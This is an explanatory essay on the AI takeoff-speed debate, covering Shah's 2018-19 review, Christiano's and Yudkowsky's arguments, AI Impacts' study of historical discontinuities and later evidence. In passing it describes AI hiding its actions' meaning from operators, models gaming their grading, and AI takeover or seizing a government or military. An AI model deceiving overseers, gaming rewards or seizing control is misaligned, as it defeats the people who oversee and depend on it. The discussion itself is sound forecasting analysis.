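# AI takeoff speed, discontinuities and compute trends: the forecasting debate of 2018-19 and how it has fared

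## What Rohin Shah's review said about forecasting

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from a modest effect on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have long disagreed about whether takeoff will be continuous or discontinuous. Progress in a continuous takeoff follows from earlier trends, though it may still become very fast, while in a discontinuous one it breaks sharply above them. The disagreement is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can do.

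Two related ideas recur in the debate. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. In the classic picture of a sudden takeoff, a single system improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up. This picture is about as old as the field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to some critical size, so he expected "only a very short transition period" before the world had a great many excellent ones.

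In January 2020 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarised two years of argument about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, in the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He left out the names of authors and organisations, hoping that readers would judge the ideas rather than the people, and he tried to explain each view in a way its holders would accept. In the review he is therefore usually reporting somebody else's argument, and his interviews from the same period are a better guide to what he believed.

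### "Continuous" in place of "slow"

People had usually asked how quickly AI would improve once it reached human level. In the review, Shah preferred to ask whether takeoff would be continuous or discontinuous, because a continuous takeoff could still be fast. Under one proposed test, takeoff counts as continuous if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Even a four-year doubling would require growth to accelerate dramatically, because world output now takes a few decades to double and exponential growth would keep that doubling time constant.

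People kept using the older terms anyway. Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, complained about them in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long understood "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. It may well take less, because AI systems help with AI research throughout and the gains start compounding early, whereas in a "fast" takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would assume they had plenty of time, and suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Raemon also found "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable, but thought they had too many syllables to catch on.

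Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in a sudden takeoff, had the opposite complaint. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing "disingenuous", since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large impact to come later. Both claims can be true, because Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was counting from the present.

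### Two posts and few replies

In the review, Shah credits the case for continuity to two posts. Their main argument is that when many people are already trying to improve something, it tends to improve steadily, and a sudden large increase in effort is unlikely. Shah wrote that he had not seen a compelling response yet, but that this did not mean researchers agreed. He named the posts a few months later, in April 2020, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. They were Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" and a page on discontinuous progress by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop. Both came out in February 2018, and they had persuaded Shah that a continuous takeoff was more likely.

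A LessWrong user also noticed the lack of rebuttals and asked about it fourteen months after the posts appeared. Rob Bensinger replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most associated with the view that takeoff will be sudden. He said that MIRI's researchers had not found time to write a proper response, and that nobody should take their silence for agreement. They tended to expect AGI to depend on new insights. Some also suspected a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has far more computing power than a good enough algorithm would need, so the algorithm takes full effect as soon as someone finds it.

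Lukas Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, suggested that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a discontinuity. If AI ability rises continuously but very steeply around human level, and developers release new systems only periodically, a project two months ahead of its rivals might be so much more capable that it gains such an advantage. To outsiders, this would look like a jump. The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it means that evidence for continuity alone cannot rule out a winner-take-all outcome.

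### Three routes to a jump

Shah also collected some specific reasons to expect a discontinuity, with the remark that they were probably not the ones MIRI's researchers would give.

One argument is that there may be a single correct architecture for general intelligence, so researchers would make little progress until they found it, and then a great deal at once. The review counters that birds and primates independently evolved different neural architectures, and both work well. (AI Impacts' *Sitemap* (2019) lists a post on the same comparison.) This makes a single correct architecture less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because neither birds nor most primates built a technological civilisation, and a defender could argue that the decisive change happened somewhere in the human line.

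Another route is cooperation between AI systems. If two systems each have an explicit utility function, a formal rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, they could agree to replace their separate functions with a joint one and then both work fully towards it. Human organisations cannot do this, because employees and managers keep interests of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and companies lose a good deal of effort to it. Merged AIs might coordinate so much better that their abilities jump, or they might win a decisive strategic advantage by building monopolies.

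Shah gave no counterpoint to this argument, but his other writing contains one. He noted elsewhere in the review that nothing in mathematics requires an AI system to have a utility function, except in an empty sense. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he described trained neural networks as bundles of heuristics that happen to go along with high reward, and doubted that one could split such a system into a goal and an intelligence. If he is right, there is no explicit utility function to merge, and for the argument to hold, AIs would need another way to commit to a common aim.

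The last route is social learning. Humans became dominant very quickly by evolutionary standards once they could learn from one another and pass on a culture, and AI systems might take off similarly once they can do the same. Gloor sketched how this could produce a threshold: a system that cannot tell good ideas from bad ones gets little from reading the whole internet, but one slightly above the threshold could read selectively, pick up better ways of learning, and compound those gains.

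Shah countered with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It learned from human-written text, so one could already describe it as processing culture, or even as doing social learning, yet no takeoff had followed. On this view, the ability starts weak and improves gradually. This is a good objection to the claim that access to culture triggers takeoff. It is a weaker objection to Gloor, who put the threshold at good judgement about what to learn, because GPT-2 had very little of that judgement.

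### Time to respond

In the review, Shah gave a practical reason to care whether takeoff is continuous, which is that it determines whether people will be able to respond to problems as they come up. Continuity does not by itself settle whether AI will improve itself recursively or whether somebody will gain a decisive advantage. Calendar time is a poor measure of people's chance to respond. If AI systems do twenty years' worth of research in one year, that year holds far more opportunity to find and repair faults than an ordinary one, provided some of the research goes to repairs. Shah therefore suggested defining takeoff speed by the amount of work that people and machines can do while AI takes off.

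Shah's own main reason for optimism was that he expected a gradual takeoff. He told AI Impacts that he put the chance at roughly 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already working on long-term risks did nothing more. He pictured systems becoming twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. He expected them to fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and researchers to learn from the failures. As an example, he said that once people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly, a large amount of research on the problem followed. If a system instead went from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week, he guessed a 70% chance of doom, perhaps more, though he said he trusted that number even less than his others. He also did not expect the first human-level AI to give its owner anything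 close to a decisive strategic advantage, which he thought might require an AI a thousand times more capable.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shah said he was 95% confident that takeoff would be gradual if AGI came within a couple of decades. His confidence fell to 80% if AGI took three to five decades and to 65 to 70% if it took centuries, because a longer wait leaves more room for a new approach to replace the current one. These figures didn't account for the opinions of people who disagreed with him, which he expected would lower his confidence.

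Buck Shlegeris, the other guest, also thought a gradual takeoff was likely, at about 70%, but found this much less reassuring. He argued that some safety problems occur in an AI as capable as a human but not in one as capable as a dog, so developers may never get to test the most important techniques on a weaker system. He also doubted that companies and governments would coordinate on caution. Shlegeris put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, compared with Shah's 5%. Since both expected a gradual takeoff, most of that gap must come from their views on how people would respond to the warning it gave them.

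### Compute and the rest of the forecasting part

Shah wrote that the most effective AI methods so far had been those that could use more compute (computing power), and that the amount used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute seems more likely than deep insights to grow continuously, so if compute drives progress, takeoff should be more continuous too. Shah argued that for any property essential to general intelligence, such as causal reasoning, some neural network could presumably encode it, so the important questions are how big the network has to be and how long training takes to find it. This was his reply to the objection that current techniques lack such a property and that no amount of compute will supply it. He granted that a lack of data could slow progress, especially for rare and dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian jumping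 in front of a self-driving car.

The rest of the review covers AI as a science and the practice of forecasting. Critics had accused researchers of inventing hypotheses after seeing their results and of trying things until something looked significant. These practices are arguably a reason to expect AGI later. Companies that need funding also have a motive to predict that AGI will come early. Others had set up a dictionary of AI terms, a database of well-made questions, and a council whose future opinions forecasters could try to predict, all to help groups make forecasts that can be checked.

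### Approximate continuity

Five years later, the idea was a working assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper of April 2025 with Shah as first author. It is the last of the paper's five assumptions about how AI will develop, and is called "approximate continuity". Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research and development effort, and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They make no assumption about how fast AI will progress in calendar time.

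They leave the calendar out because they also think runaway acceleration is plausible. They illustrate it with a simple growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and c a fixed stock of compute, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If λ/β is greater than 1, then γ is greater than 1 and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, but the curve has no break. The paper's estimates do not settle whether λ/β is greater than 1. For computer chess, the estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields, such as computer vision, the middle estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also has errors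 in both directions, since it leaves out the compute that experiments use and holds the stock of compute fixed.

Shah and colleagues use continuity to justify working step by step, testing safety methods on present systems and preparing for the abilities likely to appear over the next few increases in scale. This approach can tolerate some surprises, provided they are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort and no model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. A sudden gain should also be confined to a narrow skill, because weaknesses elsewhere will then usually limit what the system can do with it.

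Their evidence is better for broad ability than for single tasks. One study they cite predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Another found a general factor behind benchmark scores that rose smoothly while compute grew 100,000-fold. On individual tasks, they found only a few leaps from near chance to above 90%, including GPT-3's on a set of arithmetic word problems. The examples they describe came with roughly ten times more training compute. They concede that most such studies assume no change in how people prompt and equip a model. A cheap new technique discovered outside the company could give users abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

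The hardest case for the continuity assumption is AI that does machine-learning research at expert level. Shah and colleagues accept that this could well produce a large jump relative to calendar time. They maintain that progress would still be continuous, because the automated research is itself an input, and the jump would look closer to trend if measured against the labour spent preparing for it. Shah had proposed this measure in 2020. It makes the assumption harder to refute, since outsiders can estimate compute but have little way of knowing how much research a company's AI systems are doing, and one can attribute almost any jump to a jump in inputs. Continuity by this measure also gives safety teams no extra time unless they get a share of the same automated labour, so the paper's plan has AI systems take over much of the safety work.

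## Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the argument that had persuaded Shah. He published the essay on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018, while working at OpenAI. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, very likely, but he expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. Believers in a fast takeoff, as he understood them, expected AGI to arrive in a world much like that of 2018.

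### A slightly worse AI

Christiano argues that a crude version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly capable one. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims are true, growth speeds up before the most capable systems exist. He guessed that very powerful AI might bring growth of 50% a year, that 100% would take even stronger AI, and that the two would be years apart, rather than months or decades.

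Christiano's argument relies largely on investors' incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, half that sum would have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and six months of enormous profits would have justified the investment, so somebody would have made it. A sudden takeoff requires either that everybody missed this opportunity or that the cheaper system was nearly useless.

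He then went through the usual reasons for expecting a jump, and mostly replied that an intermediate stage would come first. Current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, he argued, but some AI in between will take an intermediate time. The last humans to leave a production process will be adding only a little by then, so their departure will not remove a major bottleneck and make output leap. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano granted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the historical pattern, but wrote that the arguments for a jump in AI would have persuaded him if they were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives.

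A slow takeoff in this sense is still alarming. It gives policymakers a warning and researchers some time to try out safety methods. But Christiano expected it to take only a few years, in a rapidly changing world, and thought people could easily fail to use the time.

### The four-year test

Shah's review borrowed its test from this essay: world output should complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it has to grow by about 19% a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. Two invented growth paths show how the test works.

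| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after four years | Growth in year 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% | 2.3 times the starting level | 100% | slow takeoff |
| 3%, 4%, 6%, 10% | 1.25 times the starting level | 100% | fast takeoff |

The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, because output normally doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling. Christiano applied the same ratio at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. AI Impacts stated the general rule that whenever output doubles in n years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4n years or less.

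Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff includes some very rapid growth, such as a series of doublings that take eight years, four, two, one, and so on, even though output would theoretically become infinite after sixteen years. But it also counts some takeoffs as fast that older definitions would not. AI Impacts lists one older definition under which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days. A takeoff that went from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within eighteen months would be fast by Christiano's definition but much too gradual to be fast by the older one. This difference has made it hard to agree on which side of the debate is winning.

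World output is also awkward to measure. Suppose statisticians track a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper while the other half costs the same as before. The same income now buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the figure rises only to 2.0. Most of a technological revolution could therefore be missing from the output figures if some important industries didn't change.

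### The chimpanzee objection

Christiano thought the best argument against him was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and, as far as anyone knows, not very different in design. Yet humans build nuclear power plants, and chimpanzees build nothing comparable. If AI development has a similar step, an AI just short of that step will be like a chimpanzee, and nobody will get much use out of it.

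Christiano replied that evolution selected for the survival and reproduction of individuals, not for usefulness, and that the ability of human groups to do science was almost a fluke. Chimpanzees are bad at science because nothing selected them for it. Traits that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, as the neglected features of a technology often do, while traits people are working on tend to improve steadily. AI developers are working on usefulness, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like the animal. Christiano thought it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

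Yudkowsky thought the example still held, even though evolution was not selecting for such generality. Natural selection had shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could do nuclear physics. He argued that a small change to at least one possible design therefore makes a mind vastly more general, and that AI developers could also find such a change by accident. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its argument moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The author also expected that settling the question would change little in AI safety work, because Christiano's continuous takeoff was already much faster than any mainstream view predicted.

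Yudkowsky is right that the step exists, but the evidence since 2018 has favoured Christiano's view that AI does not have to take it all at once. Language models were general in a shallow way long before they were as capable as people, and they attracted paying users at that stage. A further step of the same kind could still occur at a higher level of capability.

### Yudkowsky's other replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in an online chat, then argued about it with Christiano for about two hours. He mainly objected that Christiano had moved from a claim about technology to a claim about impact, when a system with 95% of the technology of a world-changing AI might have less than 10% of its impact. He asked which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth of the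 transactions. He added that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in its field with few new ideas.

A technology that improves smoothly can still cause a sudden change if there is a threshold in its surroundings. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from the people running it. That AI has good reason to behave, but one that is sure of hiding everything does not, and it might come only a few hours later. The AI's behaviour would then have changed completely even though its ability had grown smoothly.

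Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would raise measured economic output much, because regulation and slow adoption limit growth more than a lack of cleverness does. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. A company with world-ending AI might well be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano's essay describes believers in a fast takeoff as expecting growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view, and that he expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody died.

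Finally, he thought Christiano assumed a world with too few secrets. The investor argument works only if investors know which path leads to AGI and are already spending heavily on it. Important inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, have often come from outside the projects that were getting most of the money.

Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where the previous best work came from individual programmers. He expected AI research to attract hundreds of billions of dollars or even trillions, which would make it hard to leap ahead of rivals. He answered the threshold argument by saying that if some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first. These are strong replies to the idea of an unknown prototype in a small laboratory. They are much weaker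 against the point about regulation, since a great deal of money can go into AI without output rising.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, objected to using economic output to define takeoff speed. He argued that people should care about the point of no return, after which they can no longer do much to change the outcome. AI could bring that point well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thought before was more likely. An AI could gain control of a government or a military without several years of economic boom first. In that case, takeoff could count as fast under the four-year test, or the test might never be resolved, even if AI capabilities had risen smoothly.

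### Output, revenue and adoption

World output shows no takeoff so far. It grew by an estimated 3.4% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), a report on the International Monetary Fund's April outlook. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates output would double in 20 to 24 years, about as long as when Christiano wrote.

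By contrast, AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Yet four quarters at that level of revenue would total $68 billion, less than 0.1% of world output.

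Adoption is somewhere in between. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. These numbers are large for a young technology, but they fit Yudkowsky's remarks about slow adoption at least as well as they fit a world that AI has already transformed.

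In 2023 a defender of the slow view on LessWrong tried to calculate how much AI revenue should count as evidence. The calculation supposes that people who expect a fast takeoff think general AI will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when growth explodes, and that they give each of the six factors of ten in that range an equal probability. Revenue was then heading for about $1 billion a year, two factors of ten above the bottom of the range. Reaching that level without an explosion removes a third of the fast view's probability and shifts the odds towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds are gone and the factor is 3. Anthropic's revenue alone is now most of the way to that figure.

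Another user replied that nobody had made the prediction being tested. The user argued that expecting a fast takeoff implies no more about the earnings of ordinary AI than the conservation of energy implies about the half-life of tritium, and that anyone could have foreseen a billion-dollar market, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry. The defender asked why AI short of AGI could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

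The objection seems right about the first few billion dollars of revenue, but it gets harder to defend as revenue climbs. Still, the slow view requires AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth explodes. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in its latest quarter. Even if it kept up that pace, it would take more than three years to reach $10 trillion.

In 2025, LessWrong users drew opposite conclusions from this sort of record. One thought Christiano looked mildly better than Yudkowsky because he had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI and smoother improvement in coding ability. The user also noted that Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions, and that Christiano had apparently been wrong to expect the chipmaker Nvidia to lose its huge profit margins. Another pointed out that Christiano had predicted a world in which crazy things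 were already happening. That was plainly not yet the case, so if takeoff had begun or was only a few years off, it was the kind he would have called fast.

Christiano was right about how AI companies would grow, but his test for a slow takeoff concerns the whole economy. The longer economic output stays on its old trend while AI becomes more capable, the more abruptly it will have to accelerate if AGI is near.

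### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a bet that could be settled before the end of the world. They found this surprisingly difficult and ended up with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils in which about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked only their reputations as forecasters. Using 8% and 16% as the forecasts, a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, log₂(16/8), and no gold would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit, log₂(92/84).

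Yudkowsky won the bet in its final year. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit for each session. Olympiad coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points. OpenAI's model also reached gold level, though it was not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). A prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

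Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than gradual scaling does. He planned a somewhat smaller change if the AI could not solve the hardest problem, and DeepMind's system failed on problem 6, which counted as the hardest under his rules.

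He also warned against reading too much into the outcome. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his argument for steady progress applies to crowded fields. Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, though they needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems into formal language. The bet is better evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of AI progress than that he was wrong to expect it to be steady.

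### Christiano's later odds

Christiano has apparently become less confident in a slow takeoff. His figures at the time of the bet implied a probability of about 70%. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter wrote that Christiano had told them a few days earlier that he now put it at 40%, by his own four-year definition. This second-hand report is consistent with the bet, since a full update on the gold medal would already have lowered his probability to 50%.

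In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

That leaves very little time for a slow takeoff to come first. If the IMF's projections for 2026 and 2027 are right, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. A takeover within Christiano's three years would almost certainly happen before the doubling was complete, while output was still near its old trend, much as Kokotajlo had warned.

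## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in technology

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff relies mainly on what investors would do. AI Impacts instead looked at history to see how often technologies had made sudden jumps. It produced two works on the subject, only one of which was finished when Shah wrote his review.

The finished one was AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the February 2018 page that helped persuade Shah. It goes through eleven arguments that AGI would bring a jump. Katja Grace (2018) introduced the page in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, on the day Christiano published his essay. She wrote that she found none of the arguments "that compelling yet", but that she was probably missing something, because so many people who had thought about it disagreed.

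The other work is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of past technologies that began in 2015. The group published the main results in April 2020, three months after Shah's review. In 2018 it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, and it treated large jumps as extremely rare.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress arrived at once. Suppose the best device of five years ago scored 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year, so that one would expect 610 today. A new device scores 800. That is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

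(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

If past progress was exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but many came from short or noisy records. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War.

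Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calls a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had just two years of earlier results for comparison.

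### Bombs and aeroplanes

Explosives improved very slowly before 1945. Their power per unit weight, as a multiple of TNT's, rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, or eleven further doublings. At 500 years per doubling, those would have taken 5,500 years. AI Impacts, working from the detailed record, estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

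Grace suggested several possible reasons. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and it releases far more per kilogram than chemical reactions do. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, so the amount of destruction a given sum could buy may not have jumped. The cost data are poor, but this fits Christiano's argument, which is about the return on investment.

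The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can cause a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years, but the extra speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the record liner. AI Impacts measured this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic.

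Jumps of this kind can be predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have forecast that the first intercontinental missile would break the record by a wide margin.

AI might also improve steadily until it crosses a threshold and becomes far more valuable, or able to take over the world. In 2018 AI Impacts replied that people put effort into crossing valuable thresholds. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second were worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make it. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. This is a good reply for thresholds that people can see and want to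 cross. It does not apply to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that becomes able to hide what it is doing, because no developer is trying to build that.

### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound on the rate for similar technologies, because it had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them had gone through a big discontinuity and assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The one-third is a guess, although AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight technologies both had examined. Sempere raised his estimate to 30% for AI but said he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

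Even 8% is not negligible. Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. The 2018 page had argued from an "extremely low" base rate, so the finished study somewhat weakened the case that had persuaded Shah.

The study also supports part of Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument, that neglected traits change more abruptly than traits people are working on. Features that are not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

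The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve used to predict progress. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. If their growth was exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warships fit a hyperbolic curve better, one that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead, and it could not have been much further ahead because the curve became infinite soon after that.

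This matters for AI because many people expect AI progress to be hyperbolic once AI does the research, as in the growth model that Shah and colleagues used in 2025. Someone who extrapolates a hyperbolic curve will find almost no discontinuity in even the fastest takeoff, while someone who extrapolates an exponential may find an enormous one in the same data. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and Grace found that about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

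### Reasons to think AGI is different

On its 2018 page, AI Impacts starts from a low base rate of sudden jumps and asks whether AGI is an exception. One argument that it is holds that intelligence may come down to a single simple algorithm, since evolution found it fairly quickly and the mental moves needed for the board game Go might be most of what other intellectual work requires. Finding that algorithm could bring a jump, but if researchers already have it in deep learning, they mostly need to gather enough hardware, which would usually mean steady progress. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and that few of them caused jumps. It would change its mind given both a strong reason to think intelligence unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Progress since then looks more like the case in which researchers already had the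 algorithm, since the leading models are still neural networks trained with ever more computing power.

Another argument is that recursive self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts noted that this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but that it could look like one to people living through it. It replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate the world. It wanted a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or models showing that the relevant quantities would produce very fast growth.

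A third argument was based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself several board games. Some people thought it was a jump in one system's ability to play many games. AI Impacts had not checked, but doubted that anyone had previously put much effort into that ability, and thought one case among many would be weak evidence. It said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress contained at least one jump of ten years or more on a measure people had already been working to improve.

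AlphaGo, the earlier program that Yudkowsky cited against Christiano, is a better candidate, since programmers had worked on Go for decades. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one LessWrong user attributed AlphaGo's jump to a sudden increase in spending, and argued that such jumps should be counted separately because spending can be forecast. Another replied that several of the jumps AI Impacts found had the same cause. Both are right, and the distinction is useful mainly if nobody can outspend everyone else. The first user calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar project, spending 10,000 times as much as the largest known ones, would have been slightly less than four years ahead at the rate training compute was then growing.

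### Fast trends and small jumps

That calculation points to a weakness in the measure, because the faster a field moves, the harder it is for anything to be ten years ahead of the trend. The evaluation organisation METR tracks how long a human programmer would need for the tasks that an AI model can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Task length doubled about every 5.3 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then doubled twice in the next six months, which put Claude Opus 4.6 between four and five months ahead of the trend. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to complete tasks that take a person about 45 million hours.

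So it means little that these figures contain no ten-year jump, because a one-year jump would already multiply task length almost fivefold. Even a one-year jump may become hard to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

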